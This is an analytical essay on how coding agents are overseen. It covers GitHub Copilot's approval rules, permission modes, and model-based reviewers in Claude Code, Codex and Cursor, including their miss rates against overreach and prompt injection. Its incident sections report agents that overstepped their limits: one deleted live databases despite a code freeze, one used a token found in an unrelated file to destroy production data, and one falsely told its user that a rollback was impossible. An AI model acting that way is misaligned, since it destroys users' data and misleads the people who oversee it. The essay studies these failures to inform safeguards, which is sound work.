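Whether Copilot can merge pull requests has become less clear. By November 2026, GitHub was offering Agent Merge in its Copilot desktop app. When a user switches it on for a pull request, Copilot fixes failed checks, deals with review comments and then merges "as soon as GitHub allows". The cloud version fixes problems and can work with auto-merge, an existing option that completes a merge once every requirement is met. This seems to conflict with the cloud agent's documentation from June, which says that Copilot cannot merge. Most plausibly, the user who enables Agent Merge is delegating their own right to merge, and the repository's approval rules still apply. On that reading, a person authorizes the merge in advance, without necessarily seeing the final version of the code.

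### The second person

Long before coding agents existed, many software teams required someone other than the author to approve a change before it was merged into the main branch. A second reader may notice mistakes the author missed. The rule also protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, since one account isn't enough to change the product. Teams on GitHub can enforce it through branch protection by requiring a set number of approvals, not counting the author's own.

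According to the newsletter Main Branch, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could until recently dismiss a review that was blocking a merge, without resolving the reviewer's objections. GitHub now lets repository administrators choose which people, teams or apps can dismiss reviews.

If Copilot writes the double-charge fix, the engineer who requested it looks like a second person and could approve it. Only one human would then have been involved, and a stolen password would again be enough. To prevent this, GitHub treats the requester like the author. If the repository requires approvals, the engineer's approval doesn't count, and a colleague has to provide one. Without that requirement, the engineer can review and merge the work alone.

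Copilot can also start work without anyone asking at the time. A team can set up an automation that runs on a schedule or in response to an event, and since August 2026 a comment containing chosen words can also trigger one (GitHub, 2026). GitHub attributes the resulting pull request to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it. The rule works, although the creator may have written the instructions months earlier and may not know about the bug being fixed.

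It is less clear whether GitHub's restriction covers a colleague who joins in halfway. Suppose the engineer opens a pull request, and a reviewer asks Copilot to rewrite part of it, then approves the result after Copilot pushes the new code directly to the branch. GitHub describes its restriction as applying to the person who asked Copilot to *create* the pull request, which the reviewer didn't do. The engineer is a second human involved but may not have read the rewritten part, so a strict team would want a third person's approval or at least the engineer's agreement.

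In September 2026, GitHub added an option for Copilot's separate review tool to submit an approval that counts toward the required number, so the second reviewer can be a model (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default. Administrators can enable it for chosen repositories and limit it to certain file paths, so a payments company could allow it for documentation but not for the code that charges cards. A new commit cancels the approval, as it would a human's.

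Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the same review tool to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's cloud agent. The September announcement didn't specify whether Copilot's approval can count toward the required approvals on its own pull requests. If it can, and the repository requires just one approval, the engineer who requested the fix could be the only human involved. That would undo the protection GitHub built by excluding the requester. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) includes GitHub's estimate that the review tool finds 57% to 67% of real issues, depending on how much the customer pays per review.

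### The double-charge fix in both products

Suppose the payments repository requires one approval, starts a build on every push and deploys every merge to staging and then production. The engineer either runs Droid at its Medium setting under her own login or assigns the bug to Copilot with its default settings.

| Step | Who must approve it with Droid | Who must approve it with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
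| Edit and test | Nobody | Nobody |
| Commit | Nobody | Nobody |
| Push | The engineer | Nobody, but Copilot can reach only one branch |
| Pipeline build | Nobody, because the push starts it | Anyone with write access, including the engineer |
| Pull request | A colleague | A colleague |
| Merge | The engineer or a colleague | The engineer or a colleague |
| Staging and production | Nobody, because the merge starts them | Nobody, because the merge starts them |

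With either agent, the engineer makes one decision before the build. She makes it before the push with Droid and after the push with Copilot, when she can compare the changes in her browser. Copilot's arrangement seems better for a careful reviewer because she is deciding on finished work, whereas Droid's prompt may appear when she is halfway through another task.

If a developer raises Droid's permission setting to High, her approval is no longer required, and the first human decision is a colleague's review. By then, the pipeline has already used its own credentials to run the agent's code. Turning off workflow approval in Copilot has nearly the same result.

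The required approval is the main safeguard here, and it comes from neither agent's settings. Without it, Droid at High could push straight to the main branch. This is an ordinary use of the product, as one of Factory's sample commands at High is "fix bug, test, commit, and push to main". In this repository, that one request would send the fix to customers without anyone reviewing it first.

Neither product's settings add a decision after the merge. A company that wants someone to approve the release to production has to build that step into the pipeline.

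### Limits in the client and limits at the host

Droid's permission levels work in the client, the software that runs the agent. Many of a coding agent's actions can only be controlled there. For example, GitHub's servers can't detect Droid deleting an uncommitted file or calling the card processor from the engineer's laptop. The client can also pause before any harm happens and show which command the agent is about to run.

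But these settings restrict only the client that enforces them. If a Factory customer caps Droid at Medium, an engineer there can still push code by hand from a terminal or use another company's agent with the same login. A mistake in the client's permission code can also give an agent more freedom than its user intended. GitHub fixed one such mistake in November 2026 in Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that runs from the command line. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, a user who approved an add-on server's tools could also approve Copilot's built-in requests, such as shell commands, if the server's name matched a built-in permission type.

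Limits set at the host apply whichever client sends the request. Until April 2026, Copilot's cloud agent couldn't sign its commits, so it couldn't work in repositories that required signatures. No prompt or setting on the agent's side could get round this. GitHub solved the problem by making the agent sign its commits (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), and the repositories' rule stayed the same. Host limits still depend on who controls the host's settings, and an agent using an administrator's login might be able to change the rule before pushing.

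The host also has trouble distinguishing an agent from a person. When Droid pushes with the engineer's login, GitHub's servers treat the push as hers, so they run the workflows immediately and accept a push to any branch she can use. The natural remedy is to follow Factory's advice and give Droid the least powerful credentials that will do the job. The payments team could create a separate account for Droid whose only permission is to push to side branches.

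Giving Droid its own account would weaken the two-person rule unless the team took further precautions. An engineer can't approve a pull request that Droid opens under her login, because it counts as hers. If Droid used its own account, it would be the author and she would look like an independent reviewer. GitHub can exclude the requester as an independent reviewer of Copilot's work because it has a record of who assigned the task. For an outside agent with an ordinary account, GitHub would need that information from another source, or the team would have to require two approvals so that at least one came from someone else.

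## Automated reviewers in place of human approval: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Factory's policy singles out agents that trigger builds "without human intervention". On their more cautious settings, Droid and Copilot wait for a person's approval before the pipeline runs. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each released a mode in which a second model, rather than a person, gives most of the approvals.

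Suppose the engineer asks for the double-charge fix and goes to lunch. The agent tries to push its work to a side branch. A second model compares the push with her request and allows it, and the pipeline starts. The second model checked the push, but no human intervened, at least in the plain sense of the words. OpenAI's researchers use the words this way in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), where they write that the company's reviewer expands what its agent can do "without human intervention".

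A policy writer might still accept a model in place of a human approver if the model does the approver's job, and that judgment depends partly on how well people do the job.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Someone who answers a hundred such prompts a day, nearly always with a yes, tends to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

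These approval rates alone are weak evidence of whether people read the commands, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would have approved most of them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets, and OpenAI counts this in the reviewer's favour. Testing whether people read the commands requires including a command that they should reject.

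Anthropic compared human approval with its automated reviewer in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

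Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands before they'd had time to get tired. Trębacz and colleagues also cite lack of expertise. The artificial setting probably mattered too, since the testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer connected to a live payments database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the result while making its reviewer the default. But real developers would have to be several times more careful than these testers to close the gap.

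Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Without a model reviewer, these people would probably let their agents run commands with no review.

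In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, The Decoder reported. Auto mode didn't exist yet, so no model was reviewing the commands instead. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to the text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic cautions that part of the trend may be people adjusting the product to suit themselves, since Claude Code's default was manual approval. Still, experienced users seem to have been moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Measured by approvals, their intervention would therefore appear to fall with experience, even though they interrupted more often.

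### What runs and what stops

All three companies send only some of the agent's actions to the reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode skips review for actions that only read or search and for those the user's narrower rules allow, but it ignores very broad rules. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because version control makes them easy to inspect. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block actions. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no pass to flag anything doubtful, then checks the flagged actions in a slower pass with written reasoning.

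The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. More than twenty default rules define what the classifier blocks, including production deployments, pushes straight to the main branch and commands that disable logging. A push to the session's own working branch is allowed. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion.

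Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't access the network. Actions inside the sandbox aren't reviewed. To act outside it, Codex must request approval, and a separate Codex agent approves or refuses the request. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer sees more than Anthropic's does, including the main agent's visible updates and tool output. In OpenAI's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

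Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also relies on sandboxing and lists of permitted commands before using a model. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, because `python script.py` could be safe or dangerous depending on the script. Droid's ratings can't make that distinction because they are based largely on the command's name. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

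A block doesn't usually bring in a person straight away.

| Product | What the agent does after a block | When a person gets involved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Receives the reason and looks for a safer way | When Claude asks for permission, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex | Receives the reason, with an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround | When it finds no safer way, or after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
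| Cursor | Receives an explanation and may narrow the action or pick another tool | After some blocks; Gomes and McPeak give no fixed limit |

The automated reviewer can sometimes block an action even when the user wants it to go ahead. A Codex user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, the classifier never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

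### How often the reviewers are wrong

An automated reviewer can block harmless actions or allow dangerous ones. In March, Anthropic reported that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

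The miss rate depends partly on how many false alarms Anthropic accepts. Its quick first pass, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower pass removes nearly all of those false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

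In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, its reviewer caught 90.3% of those in which the agent overstepped and 99.3% of those involving prompt injection. The prompt injection figure covers only some kinds of attack and drops to 90.2% across all kinds, although OpenAI's researchers thought many of the additional misses weren't serious. Cursor built its tests from 6,122 labelled actions and a set of invented dangerous ones, but Gomes and McPeak don't give a miss rate. The companies used different tests, so their results can't be used to rank the reviewers.

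Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison from a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The Claude results reveal little about Anthropic's reviewer, because the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the protection. Without a reviewer, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. The Codex results are more informative about reviewers, because 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without one, so Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

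Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. By the model's grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### Five roles for the human

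*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user.

| Level | The user's role | In the double-charge fix |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The engineer plans the fix, and the agent helps when she asks |
| L2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can take over any part of it |
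| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks her whether two identical purchases could both be genuine |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for a missing password or for permission to take a consequential step |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read the logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability and the range of its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision is highly autonomous, though it can't do much.

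L4 seems to fit all three products best, since each turns to a person only for cases that the agent and the reviewer can't settle. L5 is also defensible, because roughly 93% of Cursor's Auto-review chats run without an interruption, and a user who is never asked anything is in practice an observer. When Claude Code runs from a script, there is nobody to ask, so repeated blocks end the process. There's also a case for a lower level, because a developer can interrupt the agent, redirect it or edit the code herself, which L5 rules out by definition. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's rival scale, mentions Codex's Auto-review as a help to the person approving changes, before it reaches Level 2, where people hand over a whole bounded task. L4 is still the best answer if the scale grades what the developers designed, but two sessions with the same product can differ by two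 levels.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the Feng levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run. A Claude Code user can change modes with a keyboard shortcut, so a certificate would have to cover the loosest mode unless an administrator had locked the setting. Feng and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on the distinction between L4 and L5, because the risks are similar if an L4 agent needs only a quick approval to do what an L5 agent does alone.

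An agent's autonomy level is harder to measure than to assign. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent alone, then adding human help in stages until it passes a set of tasks. An agent designed to wait for approval would fail the first run, but an incompetent agent would fail it too, so the result would not separate autonomy from capability.

The scale also only partly answers the question about human intervention, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. A reviewing model didn't make the request, so its approvals don't count as the user's involvement, and using it in place of manual approval raises the agent's level. But when one agent gives work to another, the first agent is the user, so the second could be at L2, in close collaboration, with no human involved. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous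 AI Agents* (2026) defines level A2 as agents that take consequential actions only after "required human approval or equivalent external confirmation", but leaves unclear whether a model's approval is equivalent. If it is, the three products belong at A2; otherwise they belong at A3, with agents that act autonomously within set limits.

A fixed level of oversight also suits developers poorly. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. The same person may want strict control over some files and very little over others. The paper's agent, also called Hedwig, learns when to ask from the developer's past decisions. After she approves five changes to one file, it is less likely to ask about that file again. This works if she read the changes. If she approved them carelessly because of approval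 fatigue, Hedwig could treat her approvals as a sign of trust, though it also records how carefully she reviews.

### Levels that an agent has to earn

The Feng levels describe how much a person is involved, and leave open when it is safe to involve them less. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose a scale for coding agents in which each level after the first requires evidence. At L0 the agent only suggests code. At L1 it edits files with a person's approval, and at L2 it can hand back finished work without approval at each step, provided it has either checked its claims or marked them as unchecked. L3 covers several agents building on one another's work. L4 is "unattended delivery", where the agent merges and deploys within a policy that people set and audit. (An L4 agent on the Feng scale still has a human approver, so a bare "L4" could mean either.)

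To reach the level of unattended delivery, an agent would need a signed record of where each piece of software came from, a log that others can replay, and independent tests confirming that it had completed its tasks. It would qualify for one class of task at a time and lose that status automatically if its results got worse. The agent could therefore lose its right to deploy after a switch to a new model, even if nobody had changed its credentials.

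Khan and K S studied 45 sessions with one coding agent and estimate that 23.4% of its code-editing episodes ended without any independent check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing, 186 of them without a check between the edit and the claim. All the sessions came from one developer, so the rates may be different elsewhere. The prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so it can't yet support the higher levels. Even a passed test wouldn't be enough for the double-charge fix, where the agent's own tests repeated its mistake. The independent tests required at L4 might catch that mistake if they covered the case of the second coffee.

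### Attention and authority

The main argument for model reviewers is that people's attention can lapse. Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. It also catches mistakes that a busy person could easily approve. In one internal case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier detected that Claude had instead chosen a role with full administrative control of the account.

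The main worry is that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. At launch, Anthropic's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 and reviewed agents that ran on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Codex's reviewer also comes from the same model family as the agent it reviews. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that, in a large set of GitHub pull requests, AI reviewers left fewer comments on work by their own product than on work by others. Fewer comments could mean that the reviewer missed problems or that there were fewer to find.

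Anthropic's experiment can't settle this, because its dangerous commands were planted rather than produced by Claude's own errors. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases, which did come from Claude, compared with 11% in the experiment. Shared blind spots would produce such a difference, but the sample is small and Anthropic had changed the classifier between the two measurements. A tired person would also catch few of the commands that the classifier misses, since the testers refused only six of the 116 planted commands it allowed.

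Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, argues that a model's review can't establish human authority or independence from the organisation that did the work, however good the review is. The engineer who approves a release can answer for it afterwards, and she may know things the model doesn't, such as that the shops are expecting a busy weekend. A second model doesn't meet a policy's requirement for human intervention if the purpose is to make somebody responsible for the decision, though it may meet the requirement better than she does if the purpose is to stop dangerous commands.

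A company can combine human approval with automated review. Claude Code applies any rule that requires a person's approval before it consults the classifier, so the payments team could require the engineer's approval for its release script and leave routine commands to the classifier. She would then see a few prompts a week and might well read them. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval.

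## Coding agents that damaged production systems

Droid, Copilot and Claude Code all have settings meant to stop an agent before it does something hard to reverse. Three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 show how such damage happens. A Replit agent deleted a customer's live database, an AWS service went down after engineers let Amazon's Kiro make changes, and a Cursor agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small company. All three agents were working for legitimate users, and no outsider attacked them.

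### Replit: one database for testing and live data

Replit runs an online platform where people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the production system. The agent still ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

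The freeze existed only as instructions in the chat. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says the chat included eleven warnings in capital letters and that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent also didn't need a special credential to reach the live data, because Replit apps at the time used a single database for development and production. Lemkin hadn't realised that an ordinary development session could therefore delete customer records.

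The agent then falsely told him that a rollback was impossible, and he recovered the records himself. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. He still lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, and Replit promised him compensation.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned no results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates an explanation of an earlier action the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not be accurate. The agent had also just given Lemkin false information about something much easier to check.

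Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit started giving apps separate development and production databases, improved its rollback system and gave the agent access to the company's documentation. It also began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change code. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

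### Kiro: an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, failed in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours, according to the press reports summarised in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times revealed the incident in February 2026. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the newspaper's report as relayed by WIXX, a radio station's news site.

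It isn't clear what the engineers had asked the agent to do. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese article on agent accidents, calls the issue a minor bug, but that detail comes from a series by the software company Docker, not from Amazon.

According to the Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon's staff treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, though they normally would have. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

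In a public reply, Amazon blamed user error and a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It described the interruption as brief, without giving a duration, and said no customers had contacted it about the problem. Nobody has reported any lost data. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

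This is the least well documented of the three cases. In its reply, Amazon disputes the cause but doesn't say whether Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon had told the newspaper that this incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something broke inside the company without affecting AWS's customers.

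### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

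To do this, the agent needed an access token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not known that it could also delete storage. The agent deleted the production database in nine seconds with one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

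The newest copy of the data Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, which were his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Most of the disruption therefore came before the right people at Railway got involved. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that the company also keeps separate disaster backups off-site.

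Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API request the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. It also plans to make each token's level of access clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

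Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would presumably have saved the database, but Crane needed this one to manage domains, which probably belonged to the production service. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists also mostly limit where a token works rather than what it can do there. A token that could change domains but not delete storage would have been safer, and Crane's complaint seems fair on this point.

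### Which definition would have caught them?

Replit's agent ran commands on a database, the Cursor agent sent a request to a hosting company, and Kiro reportedly tore down an environment. None of these accounts describes a commit, a push or a build as the harmful step, so the most precisely worded powers in Factory's 2025 policy would have been poor warning signs of these incidents.

Factory's broader conditions fit these incidents better. All three agents probably worked with production codebases, so the policy would cover them if meeting one condition is enough. The policy also lists powers that call for extra care. One is access to internal secrets, which the PocketOS agent had once it found the token. Another is access to critical infrastructure, which might apply to Kiro, although a tool for viewing bills is hardly critical. But the list omits changing or deleting live data, which the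 agents did at Replit and PocketOS. The policy mentions destructive actions only in its separate list of threats.

Three simpler conditions are worth testing against the same cases.

| Condition | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could change production | Yes, but the customer didn't know | Yes, with more access than Amazon expected | Yes, through a token nobody meant it to use |
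| No second decision before the harmful step | Yes, only written instructions | No second person had to approve | Yes, the API asked for no confirmation |
| Test and live systems overlapped | Yes, one database | Not reported | Yes, the token worked on both |

Production access is the obvious condition to put in a policy, and it could have flagged all three agents, but only if somebody had looked for access the agent could obtain as well as access it had deliberately been given. Crane would honestly have answered "no" on a form asking whether his agent had production access. Somebody searching the files on the agent's machine could have found the token, but would also have had to know what it allowed the agent to do.

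The effect of missing approval is harder to judge, because it depends on what the approver would have seen. The Cursor agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it indicated that the volume held live data. A developer who saw it during a staging task might well have approved it, especially after fifty harmless requests. Crane proposes that deletions require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as an email or a text message. That would work better if the message also named the database and listed the services using it.

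Factory's idea of a one-way action fits the PocketOS case well. Deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard was reversible for 48 hours, but the same deletion through its API was permanent, as far as Railway's customers could tell. A company therefore can't classify "delete a volume" without knowing whether the agent will use the dashboard or the API. Railway's delay works regardless of why someone deleted the data, so it would also help when an engineer is careless.

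### Keeping test data and live data apart

Developers have long tested on separate copies of their data so that mistakes don't reach customers. Replit now enforces this separation. According to its documentation, the agent can edit the development database but can't modify the production one, which it reads through a read-only copy.

When a user publishes an app, Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, to the live one. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the renaming when asked, the column's data is lost. Keeping the two databases separate gives the user a better chance to catch the agent's mistake before it affects live data, provided the user reads the warning.

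An app can also use another company's database, with a password the user has stored in Replit. The customers' records would then be in that database, not in the production database that Replit protects. Replit also had an older problem in which copied apps could keep using the original app's database. It shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's data was deleted.

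PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but this did not protect production because the token was valid in both. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the payments company from the earlier examples kept a production token in its staging files, its agent could make the same mistake while fixing the double charge.

An agent working on a test copy can also damage the original files if the two are linked. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of his files. The copy contained 614 links to the original folders. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's Git history, which was on the same computer, so the developer couldn't use Git to restore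 earlier versions. The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for the agents that help build MewDesign, a commercial design product: permission to act in a less critical environment never implies permission to act in a more critical one. A person approves one exact version of the code for the test environment, and any later commit cancels the approval. The agents may release that version to the test environment, but only people can release anything to production.

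This rule would have helped PocketOS only if something other than the agent had enforced it. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own system, where some prohibitions are instructions that the agent could ignore. Their study covers five pull requests that reached the testing stage at one company, so it shows that a team can work this way but not that doing so prevents accidents.

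### Did the model's ability matter?

Crane expected people to say he should have used a better model, so he pointed out that he had been running what he called the most capable model in the industry, with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, an article on a Russian security news site, that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Better models haven't eliminated this kind of mistake.

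The agent's skill may even have made the PocketOS incident worse. A weaker agent might have stopped at the mismatched credential and reported an error. This one looked for another credential, found it in an unrelated file and wrote a valid request to Railway's API. Developers pay for agents that can get past obstacles, but the same skill lets an agent get past obstacles that should stop it.

On the other hand, a more careful model might have checked which environment the volume belonged to, or asked. Carefulness is also an ability, though it isn't what policies usually mean by a significant advance in code generation or tool use. Nobody has published a rerun of these incidents with different models and the same access, so there's no way to tell whether the model or its access mattered more.

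A rule based only on the model would have missed differences in what the agent could access. Opus 4.6 was available to anyone with a Cursor subscription, and most subscribers presumably didn't have a token for PocketOS's storage in a file. A threshold low enough to cover the model would have put all of those subscribers in the same class as Crane. At Replit, any model that could write a database command was capable enough to do the damage.

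### User error or agent error

Amazon has a serious argument that a misconfigured role caused the outage. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, and narrower permissions would have stopped both the engineer and Kiro. The same reasoning applies to Crane's token. Some users also accept the blame. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who gave an agent access to his production systems on Google Cloud, where it "promptly wiped a production database password". Yegge called running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid".

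Amazon's argument relies on what could happen, though, and leaves out how likely it is. Companies often give engineers more access than they need because they trust them not to use it strangely. An engineer sent to fix a problem in a billing tool can delete the whole environment but very rarely would. If an agent is more likely to do so, permissions that were tolerable for the engineer become dangerous when the agent inherits them.

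Abdelwahab makes much the same point, although his company had an obvious interest in blaming the agent. He writes that agents move faster than people and that their interpretation of a task can drift from what the user asked. Unlike people, an agent may not know that production and staging mean different things even when the API treats them alike. He concludes that agents are stretching the assumptions behind Railway's API. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

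Speed seems to have mattered less than unpredictability in the PocketOS case. A person who sent the same request would have lost the database in the same nine seconds, but the token's owner hadn't expected anything working on staging to search unrelated files for a credential and use it to delete storage. Speed matters more in longer operations, such as Claude Code's 103-second deletion of the linked files, because a person deleting them by hand would probably have noticed something wrong.

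It may not be possible to divide the blame clearly. At PocketOS, the database would have survived if the token had had narrower permissions, if the agent had asked first, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. Each of these failures could reasonably be called the cause, and each implicates a different company. Vendors tend to choose the explanation that blames someone else, but Masad accepted that Replit's agent should never have been able to reach the live data.

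Calling an incident "user error" affects what gets fixed. It can lead to a reminder to be careful, which wouldn't have helped Lemkin, who had already warned the agent eleven times. It can also lead to better access rules, as it did at Amazon, where the new peer review addresses the problem whoever was at fault. A policy writer can require a second person's approval for production access without deciding whether an agent or its user made the mistake.

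It can also be hard to find out what happened. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper's sources said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a television show from a production server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. TV4 has kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell whether a person deleted the files or gave an agent the access to do it.

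### The missing denominator

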